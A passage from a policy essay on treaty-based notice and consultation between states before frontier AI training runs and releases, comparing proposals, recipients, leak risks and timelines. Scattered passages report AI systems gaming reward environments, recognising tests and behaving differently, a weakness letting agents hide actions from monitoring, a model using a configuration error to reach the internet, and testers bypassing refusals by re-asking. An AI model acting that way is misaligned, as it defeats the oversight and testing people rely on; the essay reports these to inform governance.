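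DualChem, an American test from October 2026, is an example of what a receiving government could use. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with the US government's AI testing centre and tried it on roughly 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use.

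The last finding is more useful to a neighbour than the scores, because it reveals a weakness in the safeguards that a developer could fix before release. The scores are harder to interpret, because accuracy alone does not show whether a model that answers 67% of the questions correctly would greatly help an untrained person or offer little more than a textbook.

In joint tests, evaluators from several countries assess the same models together, so no government has to rely on another's report of the results. Under mutual recognition, one state would accept another's tests as if it had run them itself. This would help countries without evaluators and save developers from repeating the same tests in thirty countries. The IDAIS statement recommends that states recognise one another's safety frameworks and make them comparable, even where the details differ.

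A state can recognise another state's test results only if those results exist. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that American tests of hacking ability remain voluntary. If a company opted out, a state that relied on those tests would have no results for that company's models. A recognition agreement would therefore need a minimum list of tests, and it should let the receiving state repeat any test whose result it doubted.

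A common standard might come from industry first. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for AI safety by early 2027. If its members wrote safety cases in one format, governments could compare them more easily. However, governments might hesitate to recognise a standard the companies had set for themselves.

The United States and China are further from agreeing on tests. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found considerable overlap in concerns about transparency and reliability. This might give negotiators some shared vocabulary. But the documents mostly discuss transparency as what a company tells its users, and a government can favour that while refusing to disclose anything to a rival government.

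### What governments have tested together

Governments have already run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

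Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise to test whether models follow their safety rules equally well in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. This subject suits international work because a developer that tests mainly in English may miss a safeguard that fails in Swahili or Korean, and countries where people speak those languages are better placed to find the failure.

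A third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The members divided the work. The EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

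These exercises mainly produced a shared method. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* presents the third exercise as a step towards common practices for testing agents and towards safety tests in many languages. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. None of the exercises reviewed a particular model before its release, so they show that officials from nine or ten governments can agree on how to run a test, but not that they could do so in the 60 days between training and release in the example run.

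The network's membership also limits what it can do for a notification treaty. China is not a member. The United States is, but the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* does not list it among the participants in the third exercise. A treaty that relied on the network would have the most practised testers in many of the states that might be harmed, but it would still need China and the United States, which build most of the models, to provide access to them.

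### Models that notice the test

Some models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). Better evaluation methods help less with such models, because a reassuring report might describe only how the model acts when it suspects it is being tested.

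OpenAI's September guidelines would partly address this by having developers track how often a model recognises a test and set a level above which the run could not go ahead. Developers would also keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide it. A full evaluation report could include how often the model recognised a test. If it had mentioned being in a test in 30% of the transcripts, a reader in another country would know to discount the result.

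This depends on the model stating its suspicion. OpenAI says a model is harder to monitor if it leaves such thoughts out of its reasoning. Other states would therefore also need information after release. The IDAIS statement proposes automatic checks that a safety case's assumptions still hold, with a safe shutdown if someone runs the model outside the setting it was approved for. The home government could report any failed check as an update to the original notice.

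### Trade secrets and leaks

Companies will object that a foreign government might hand their plans to a competitor. Belfield, who had home governments in mind, thinks that giving sensitive information to a government should not break competition law, and that companies which need to share security practices with each other can do so through a third party or a government. A foreign government that owns or subsidises a rival developer is a harder case, because any file it receives may effectively go to the rival too.

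Much of the information loses its value quickly. The end date of training, for example, is worth keeping secret in the first month but is of little use to anyone after the model is released. A treaty could let the developer mark each item with a date after which the receiving government could publish it. Cost figures and data sources would need longer protection, which is one reason to leave them out of the notice.

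Details of weaknesses need more care. A list of software flaws that a model has found would help defenders in state C repair their systems, but anyone who stole the list could attack those systems first. The notice could name the kind of software at risk, while details of the flaws go only to the software's makers, who can fix them. Similarly, Belfield would let a company tell the public that its security is adequate but give the details only to trusted governments.

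Test questions need protection too. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill. If thirty governments each received the questions, some questions would probably leak into training data, and scores would rise without any improvement in the skill being tested. A state could share its method and a few sample questions and withhold the rest. The receiving state would then have to trust the score or ask its own testers to write a second set of questions.

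### Who writes the case

A developer that wants to release a model has a much stronger incentive to make its safety case persuasive than to look for faults in it. The draft articles allow a similar conflict of interest but rely on a public authority to evaluate the operator's study. That works if the authority has people who can find the study's mistakes, but few governments have people with that expertise in frontier AI.

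The IDAIS statement proposes independent audits before deployment, with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. For the most capable models, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Developers have begun to accept outside evaluators, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the results are useful. Auditors with access to a developer's building still need to know which documents to request, such as a particular network map.

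OpenAI's dissent is the easiest remedy, and it would work well across borders. An official in state C who received a 200-page safety case would struggle to find its weakest point, whereas whoever writes the dissent knows the system and is assigned to find that point. A treaty could require the state of origin to send the dissent and the developer's reply along with the case. Employees might write milder dissents if they knew foreign governments would read them, so the state of origin might have to commission a second one from someone the developer does not employ.

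## Who should receive the notice

Under the draft articles on transboundary harm, the state of origin notifies the states likely to suffer significant harm. For a dam or a smelter, a map is largely enough to identify those states, because the harm travels downstream or downwind.

An AI model can affect countries far from the one where it was developed. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons. Many models are available online, through an interface or as open versions, so they reach the whole world at once. Thieves might copy a model that its developer meant to keep private. Someone could use a model to design a pathogen in one country and release it in another, or to target people anywhere with propaganda and fraudulent emails. Running a trained model also takes far less compute than training it, so many firms and governments could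 use models they could not have built.

In the example run, state A could therefore read the environmental rule as requiring it to notify every country, because any of them might suffer harm, or none, because it cannot show that harm to any particular country is likely. A government that wanted to keep the project quiet would probably choose the second reading. The right to request notice would not help much, because a state needs reasonable grounds for concern to make a request, and it would have no such grounds if it had never heard of the training run.

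The rule works better once testers have found a specific threat. For example, they might discover on day 95 that the model can break into a type of hospital software used only by state C and six other countries. Those seven countries are affected states in the ordinary sense, and they can repair their systems before release.

Sometimes the affected states have little in common except the infrastructure they depend on. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, describes strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 and the outages that spread to banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A model that disabled a large cloud provider could similarly harm other states that depend on it, so the state of origin would need to know which countries' public services run on which providers'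 servers.

### Four possible recipients

A treaty could send notices to selected affected states, to all states, to an international body, or to a small group of states with the expertise to assess them. The best choice depends on what each recipient could do with a notice.

| Recipient | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Selected affected states | Repair the systems at risk and ask for changes to the project | Help countries that the state of origin failed to identify |
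| All states | Alert their own hospitals, utilities and police | In most cases, judge whether the developer's evidence is sound |
| An international body | Compare notices, ask about gaps and explain the risks to others | Protect any country's systems itself |
| A small group of capable states | Test the model and press software makers for repairs | Speak for the countries left out |

Notifying only a small group could help other countries more than the table suggests. If American officials learn that a model can attack a common operating system, and the operating system's maker releases a patch, hospitals in state C benefit too. But someone in state C still has to install the patch, and the group would probably not look at software that a local company wrote for the country's tax office.

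Sending every notice to every state would avoid that problem, but many governments could not interpret them. Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* points out that not all states can extensively review the AI applications they are thinking of adopting, and suggests that an international body could tell them which tools have been tested and certified. A ministry without AI specialists would need similar help to decide whether a notice of a very large training run required action.

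Consultation is also harder when many states receive the notice. State A could not hold separate talks with 192 other states in the 60 days between training and release, but an international body could collect their comments and present the main ones together.

### Who reports to whom in existing proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals for international agreements and proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. The table compares the treaty with five other proposals.

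| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | What the recipient may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's International AI Agency | Companies, before a frontier run | Their own government, whose safety institute may tell its partners | The government might eventually refuse approval. The agency sets standards and monitors compliance |
| Trager and colleagues' International AI Organization | Companies that need a licence | Their national regulator | The regulator decides on the licence. The organisation decides whether to certify the state |
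| Venice statement from IDAIS | Developers | Domestic authorities | Authorities could require expert approval of a safety case. The international body ensures that states adopt minimum measures |
| Conditional treaty from Scholefield and colleagues | Developers, through audits, and cloud providers | Safety institutes, and a designated authority for cloud reports | Whether the risk is unacceptable, in which case states must ensure that development pauses |
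| Draft agreement from Scher and colleagues | States | A Coalition Technical Body | American and Chinese inspectors can each refuse a run, and the body can order a pause |
| Binding core from Stauffacher | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

In half of these proposals, a company reports only to its own government, which may or may not pass the report on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives the example that one safety institute might tell another that a company intends to begin training on 1 September. That would be advance notice between states, but only partner institutes would receive it.

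The agency proposed in the same paper would not have to receive every notice. It could start by checking, after a model's release, whether the company had notified the relevant government and shared its risk assessments. Inspections of data centres might follow much later. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model for inspections.

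He also expects the AI agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American chip export controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. The IAEA, by contrast, includes 92% of the UN's members. An allied agency could help Japan learn about a training run in the United States, but it would have no right to information about one in China.

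Trager and colleagues would have national regulators deal with the companies, keeping more of the companies' information within each state. This should make states with leading laboratories less afraid of losing their secrets. The international organisation would judge whether each state's oversight met a common standard, much as international bodies for aviation and shipping do with national authorities. Other states could restrict trade with a state that fell short of the standard. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the proposal suggests requiring licences above 10^24 FLOP, so the example run would need one. State C would know from state A's certificate that A had a competent regulator, but not that a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP was about to start.

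The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 wanted an international body to ensure that states adopt "model registration, disclosure and tripwires". Tripwires are presumably preset warning levels that trigger stricter measures. Registration could give advance notice if developers had to register models before training them, but the statement does not specify when they must register or who may read the entries. The version Gardels printed also includes a call for research into methods that would let states check one another's "declarations of significant training runs". The signatories therefore seem to have expected governments to declare such runs to each other eventually.

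The conditional treaty would give testers much more power. Safety institutes would set the compute threshold, test models at intervals during development, and decide whether the risk was acceptable. If they decided it was not, governments would have to make sure development paused. Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover military as well as civilian models, and say it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. They also cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so other institutes would have to accept its results. If so, the decision to pause an American model would rest largely on American tests, even though the treaty gave that decision to an international network.

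The draft from Scher and colleagues would give recipients the most information and the strongest powers. A report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Staff of the technical body would read the data under supervision, with a log of who had seen what. Inspectors could not remove any data or storage devices. The body could also ask for copies of the model during training.

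The United States and China would receive information about every declared run, and either could veto it, a power that the draft articles deny to affected states. The two countries could invite others into their discussions and show them sensitive information, but would not have to. These notices would cover only fairly small runs, because the draft that gives the two countries this role bans any run above 10^24 FLOP, including the example run.

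In these proposals, the more power a recipient has, the more of a developer's secrets it needs to see. An organisation that certifies regulators can do much of its work without seeing a company's code, but an inspector who has to approve a training run needs to see a great deal. In the MIRI draft, that inspector may work for a rival government.

Stauffacher focuses more on which countries an agreement must satisfy than on who reads the files. The binding part of his proposal would cover only loss of control over frontier systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. He models it on the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system.

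His trigger is much like the Strategic Foresight Group's, which combines compute with demonstrated capability, so it could not apply before training. A treaty based on this core would need a separate rule for planned training runs and would need to name who should receive the notice.

### The cost of a longer list

Every additional recipient is another place from which a file can leak. If each of *n* recipients has a probability *p* of leaking it, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

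1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 10% with ten recipients and about 85% with 192, which is every UN member except the state of origin. To keep the total risk at 10% with 192 recipients, each would have to leak only about one file in 1,800.

The formula assumes that all recipients are equally careful, but some foreign ministries have decades of experience handling other countries' military secrets, while others have little money for computer security. It also assumes that leaks are independent. If many ministries used the same email provider, one intrusion could expose dozens of copies. Leaks would then tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one would be lower than 85%.

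The formula also doesn't count repeated notices. If ten recipients each received twenty notices a year, with a separate 1% risk of a leak each time, the chance of at least one leak during the year would be about 87%. A short list of recipients can therefore become as risky as a long one if the treaty requires enough notices.

The file could also leak without any treaty, because the developer's staff, the cloud company and the home government already know much of what it contains. The calculation covers only the extra risk that notice creates. It does not measure the damage from a leak, which would be far greater for an unrepaired software flaw than for a training date.

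An international body looks like a single recipient, but its risk of leaking a given file may be higher than 1%. It would hold every developer's files, so spies would have more reason to attack it than to attack any one ministry. Even so, its risk would have to reach almost 10% to match the chance that at least one of ten ministries leaks the file, if each has a 1% risk.

### Countries that host no developers

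People in countries without AI developers may be harmed by a dangerous model while getting little of the profit and no say in how the developer works. Trager and colleagues observe that every country has a stake in the problem but not all have meaningful representation. They would give states without frontier developers seats on the international organisation's board.

There is also a practical argument for including these countries. Stauffacher cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. He argues that most nations will not accept binding rules that look like an attempt by the leading countries to stop others from catching up. The benefit he has in mind for them is access to the technology, such as help with adapting open models and shared regional computing centres. But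 a government that agreed to rules on extreme risks would also have reason to expect a warning before another country took such a risk. Early warning may be worth most to poorer countries, whose hospitals and utilities can take longer to repair their software.

The security argument against notifying governments is that some might misuse the information, such as a list of vulnerable software. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to gain access to leading laboratories' technology.

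The risk that recipients will leak or exploit a developer's secrets is a strong objection to sharing the full file, but it gives little reason to exclude small states in particular. The governments best able to steal or exploit those secrets are mostly powerful ones, which would have a strong claim to join any small group of capable states. Sending the file only to the United States, China and a few others would reduce the number of possible leaks, but the recipients that developers fear most would still have it.

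### A short notice for all, the full file for a technical body

The fairness case and the security case mostly concern different information. State C needs to know that a powerful model is coming, roughly when, and whom to call if something goes wrong. It does not need the data centre's address or the forecast scores on each cyber test. Under a treaty, every state could therefore receive a short notice, and a technical body could receive the restricted file.

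For the example run, the short notice would name the developer and give the public entries from the specimen notice. The parties could publish it, so foreign ministries would not have to guard a document with an 85% chance of leaking.

The technical body would read the full file and could then help the other states in three ways. It could question the state of origin about gaps or inconsistent figures. It could tell all governments whether it had unresolved concerns, without revealing the details. And once tests showed which systems were at risk, it could identify the countries that used them, so that the state of origin could send each a specific warning. The environmental rule about affected states would then become useful again.

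Under this arrangement, a state could find it hard to take part in consultations. For example, state C cannot suggest removing the biological data from a training run if it does not know the run includes any. Supervised reading, which Scher and colleagues propose for the body's own staff, could also help states. An official from state C could read the relevant pages at the body's offices and leave without a copy.

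State A might also deliberately write the short notice too vaguely to be useful. To prevent this, the treaty would have to list the minimum contents, including a contact who can answer urgent questions, and let the technical body send back incomplete notices.

States would find it harder to agree on who works for the body. If its experts came mainly from the United States and China, other countries might think it served only those two. If they came from all over the world, the United States and China might withhold their developers' files from the body and use a channel of their own instead. Other states might then receive only the short notice, though that would still be more than the certification proposal guarantees them.

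### Whether a UN body could do it

Neither of the United Nations' two new AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, appears to have a mandate to receive notices of training runs or releases. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. It asked the panel, whose forty experts serve in a personal capacity, to assess and report on existing research. The Dialogue is a forum where governments and others discuss cooperation.

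Stauffacher proposes larger roles for both the panel and the Dialogue. The panel would review the threshold for his binding core at fixed intervals, and the Dialogue would be the place to negotiate it, together with promises of access to AI. Neither proposal would have the panel or the Dialogue receive notices.

The panel would be poorly suited to holding full files, because its experts serve part-time and work for universities or companies, so they are not equipped to protect other people's secrets. It could use published short notices to report each year, for example, how many large runs took place and which dangers developers expected. The Dialogue includes all UN members, so it could host the negotiations over what a short notice must contain.

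A separate agency is more likely to be able to handle restricted files. Scholefield and colleagues recount that a UN conference approved the IAEA's statute in 1956 and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty expanded its mandate in 1968. States could build an AI agency in stages too, starting with an office that publishes short notices and letting it receive full files once enough governments trusted it.

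## Fitting notice and consultation into AI release schedules

Whoever receives a notice needs time to study it and reply. Environmental law allows months for this, while frontier developers now launch new models every few weeks.

The draft articles in the United Nations' *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) allow six months for a reply to a notification, and any consultations come after that. Some governments would need the full six months to reply. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) considered the same period reasonable for river projects, but it warned that many states might lack the resources and technology to study a plan in that time and suggested allowing extensions.

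Complete assessments take much longer. UNECE's *Review of Implementation of the Convention* (2008) lists how long governments said procedures under the Espoo Convention took between 2003 and 2005. The shortest, for the renovation of an Estonian power plant, took eight months. A Bulgarian nuclear power plant took fifteen months, a Croatian flood protection project two years, and British dredging projects three years. These figures are rough. For example, Bulgaria counted six months for the public hearings on its nuclear plant, while Romania, the affected state, counted four. According to UNECE (2004), consultation alone lasted between three weeks and three months in the Netherlands and, exceptionally, up to two years in France.

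Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, at intervals of 45, 39 and 21 days. The intervals within each product line were longer, at 84 days for Fable and 60 for Opus, but still less than half of a six-month reply period. If every launch needed its own six-month reply period and Anthropic kept up this pace across both lines, it would have about five notices open at any time.

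A power station can still run for decades after waiting fifteen months for a permit, but an AI model's lead over its competitors is much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days from March 2023, but the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts even a tiny increase as a change of leader, so some of these leads would be longer if it counted only clear differences. It finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score rises about seven points during a six-month wait, which is nearly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

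### The example run's calendar

If notice of the example run goes out when training starts on day 0, the six-month reply period ends around day 182, which is 32 days after the planned release on day 150. For the period to end before release, notice has to go out at least 32 days before training starts.

| Procedure | Length | Latest start for a release on day 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month reply period | 182 days | Day −32 |
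| Six-month reply period, then three months of consultation | 273 days | Day −123 |
| Whole procedure, as for the Estonian power plant | 8 months | Day −93 |
| Whole procedure, as for the Bulgarian nuclear plant | 15 months | Day −306 |
| Whole procedure, as for British dredging | 3 years | Day −945 |

Under these dates, only the release has to wait. If the treaty treats training as the activity that needs authorisation, the reply period has to end by day 0, when training starts, and notice has to go out by day −182. The developer might not know its plans well enough by then. Erben and colleagues think a developer has a firm compute figure at most four weeks before training, so even a notice on day −32 would rely on a rougher estimate.

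Waiting for test results causes a longer delay. With staged triggers, state A would send its notice of a dangerous capability by day 98. Six months later is day 280, which is 130 days after the planned release.

A shorter limit would nearly fit the release schedule. Germany told UNECE that it normally allowed 30 days for the answer to a first notice and six to eight weeks for the assessment documents. Six weeks from day 98 would end on day 140, and eight weeks on day 154. However, in its first answer under the Convention, an affected state only has to say whether it wants to take part, which is much easier than judging a 200-page safety case.

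### Giving notice earlier

A government could send notice when a developer plans the data centre or the training run, rather than when the chips are ready. Companies already assess risks while they plan a frontier run, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out, so earlier notice need not add much work. A new data centre also usually needs a building permit, and the government can attach the notice to that decision, but many countries make no official decision about training.

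Early notice gives the neighbour more time but less detail. When construction starts, nobody knows what the model will be able to do, and the data centre might train a dozen models or none. State B might not know which developer will rent it. Early notice therefore suits questions about the site, such as its physical security and internet connections, better than questions about a particular model.

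### Assessing a whole programme

Another option is to assess a developer's plans for a whole year at once, then report only changes to them. Environmental law has a precedent in a 2003 protocol that, according to the United Nations, applies the Espoo Convention's principles to plans, programmes, policies and legislation.

In an AI version, the developer would describe its planned runs, the most compute it expects to use, the abilities it expects the models to have, and its security and testing. Other states would have up to six months to comment on the plan. Each run or release that stayed within the plan would need only a short notice. If a developer launched a model every 35 days, one long procedure would replace about ten a year.

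A developer would be tempted to describe its plans so broadly that nothing counted as a change. A state could resist this by approving plans only up to stated limits on compute and ability. But some abilities appear suddenly, and a year-long plan will miss more of them than a notice about one run.

Assessing a programme can also be slow. The Netherlands reported that assessments took two to three years for spatial, land-use and other plans, compared with one to two years for industrial projects. If assessing an AI plan took that long, the plan would be out of date before anyone approved it, so the treaty would need a firm deadline for assessing plans as well.

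### Matching the deadline to the size of the step

A treaty could allow two weeks for comments on a small update and six months for a model that is far more capable than its predecessor. The most dangerous releases would then have the longest delays, but officials would first have to agree on what counts as a small update.

Current measures are too imprecise to settle close cases. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 161, with a confidence interval from 158 to 169. That 11-point range equals more than nine months of progress at the frontier, so two officials could disagree in good faith about which deadline applied. Developers could also split a large step into several small ones. To prevent this, the treaty could require each update to be compared with the last version that other states had the full period to study.

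Parties to the Espoo Convention have had similar disagreements. UNECE (2008) mentions agreements between neighbours to settle deadlines, what happens when a notified state does not respond, and what counts as a "major change". AI negotiators would have to settle the same points before the first notice, because two weeks would be too short to settle them. Even then, two weeks would favour governments with their own AI specialists, and a state with the limited resources AALCO described might never manage to comment on a small update.

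### Evaluators with continuing access

Standing evaluators would follow a developer's models throughout training, so they would not have to start from the beginning when a notice arrived. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes continuing work of this kind with American and British government testers.

In a pilot of such access at OpenAI earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

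Other states would be unable to judge for themselves. State C would have to trust people whom state A or the developer had chosen, unless the treaty gave other states a say in choosing them. Access also does not guarantee a correct finding. Anthropic had full access to its own models, but its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as what it found later, after cybersecurity incidents.

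### A standstill only above a danger threshold

A treaty could let most releases go ahead after notice and impose a standstill only when a model exceeds a defined level of danger. The draft articles set a similar condition for requiring notice.

The disadvantage is that the delay comes when a model is almost ready, which gives the developer another reason not to test for the danger. State A could soften this by allowing a limited release while it waits for replies. The German broadcaster DW reported in the summer of 2026 that the US government had asked OpenAI for a similar limit, restricting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. With a limited release, other states would have to accept that some outsiders were using the model before they had replied.

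A yearly plan combined with a standstill for dangerous models probably gives up the least. Other states would get months to consider what can be known in advance, and only a few releases would have to wait. The standstill would still have to be closer to six weeks than six months.

### What the pauses of 2026 suggest

Several pauses in 2026 give some evidence on whether developers could tolerate a standstill. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion and the first signs that Astra might be critically dangerous. It used the time to better isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI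 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems and fixed the flaws they found before resuming.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company twice paused parts of its own work. In April it froze changes to the environments in which its models practise tasks, because many rewarded cheating or were faulty. It flagged more than 10% of the environments. In the summer, after its models had entered real computer systems during tests, it paused the riskier environments and outside cyber evaluations.

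The only compulsory stop came on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the government was concerned about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

| Length in 2026 | What stopped | What continued |
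|---|---|---|
| About a month from April | Changes to Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments | Launches, including Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April |
| 12 to 30 June, 18 days | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models |
| Two weeks before 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. The largest planned run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs, evaluations, customer products |
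| Several weeks in summer | Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and outside cyber evaluations | Lower-risk training |
| 20 September to 1 October, 11 days | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests with teams of agents |

No foreign state imposed any of these stops. Washington acted as Anthropic's home government, and did so after release. The closest thing to prior notice was OpenAI telling the US administration that it planned to delay Astra. A White House official called this voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

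The pauses suggest that a large developer can stop part of its work for two to four weeks and stay in business. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 the day after it reported that some of its training environments were still on hold. But OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

These stops are weaker evidence for a standstill that depends on another state's reply. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop, had repairs to make in the meantime, and could restart when they were satisfied. None of the stops in the table lasted close to six months.

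The June order shows how a compulsory stop can go wrong. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The company therefore cut off all its customers. It also complained that the government had not given it detailed written support for its position, whereas the draft articles require a state that asks for notice to document its grounds. A standstill before release would at least avoid taking a product away from people who already depend on it.

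### Who gains from a delay

Many people in the industry object that delay helps less careful competitors. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and Axios quotes the company's argument about what happens if one developer pauses alone.

A long standstill could matter because competing developers release similar models only months apart. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by as little as four. If only American releases had to wait six months, the average gap between release dates would shrink to about one month, and some Chinese models would come out first. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Anyone might therefore be able to download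 a model with similar abilities before the reply period for the closed one ended.

Anthropic says a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but pacing across the whole field needs coordination between governments and industry, and others must be able to verify it. The company wants a lawful mechanism for field-wide pacing as soon as possible. A treaty standstill would qualify if it bound developers in every member state, because a careful developer would then lose nothing to its rivals in those states.

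The reply does not cover developers in countries that stay outside the treaty. Their gain depends mainly on how long the standstill lasts. At its recent pace, the frontier advances about half a point on Epoch AI's index in two weeks and about seven points in six months. During a standstill on release, the developer could still sell its current models and train the next one, so it would lose sales but little research time.

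### When the model changes after assessment

Developers keep changing their models, so an assessment can be out of date before the reply arrives. OpenAI, for example, had delayed large training runs for future versions of Astra, but had already restarted one by the time it confirmed that Astra was critically dangerous.

The draft articles require a new authorisation for any major change but do not define "major". Parties to the Espoo Convention have used different tests, according to UNECE. Croatia counted a change of 30% as major, Estonia any change that required an amended permit, and Norway any change that exceeded the Convention's listed criteria.

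A percentage threshold would work badly for AI. If a treaty applied Croatia's figure to training compute, the developer in the example run could add up to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 27 days of further training on the whole cluster, without a new assessment. The later training of DeepSeek's R1, which added about 20%, would have counted as minor. Removing a model's safeguards would also count as minor, because it takes no training compute.

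The developer should repeat a fixed set of tests after each change and compare the results with those of the last version that other states assessed. It should also report new tools, weaker safeguards and a wider group of users, since these can make the same model more dangerous. Whoever decides whether a change matters can still be wrong. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. A treaty could therefore require the state of origin to record its reasons whenever it treats a change as minor.

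An assessment can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the United States issued an order against it because of a possible way around its safeguards. A discovery like that should reopen the assessment.

Changes that make a model safer need different treatment, because if each one started another six months of waiting, developers would have good reason to refuse the improvements that consultation is supposed to produce. In February, for example, Anthropic saw signs of cheating in its Mythos Preview model, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. Regulators might also ask for more safeguards or further training before they allow a release, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts.

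A treaty could instead let a developer make a repair immediately, as long as it repeats the relevant tests and reports the results. In the example run, state C might ask for a new safeguard on day 140, when a six-week reply period ends. The developer could add it by day 145, spend five days testing the changed model, and still release on day 150. If the tests showed that the repair made the model more dangerous in another way, the developer would have to delay the release.

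## Notice before releasing open-weight models

A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its parameters, also called weights. Bengio and colleagues explain that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can get a copy from someone who has already downloaded it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

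Users can also remove the safeguards, for example by training the model further on harmful material, though they may not need to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the British government's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Because copies run on users' own machines, the developer also cannot see what people do with the model or ban those who misuse it.

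Consultation between states could therefore prevent harm at its source only before the weights are published. After that, the state of origin could not suspend the release even if an affected state asked it to. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect as publication, but nobody can give advance notice of a theft, so only a duty to warn in an emergency could apply.

### What other states could do with the time

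A notice before publication would give other states time to repair vulnerable software, though it would not let them block the release. Those repairs have to reach users before the weights come out. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can study the code to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. If a notice led to a rush of published fixes, and the model came out before hospitals had installed them, the notice could help attackers.

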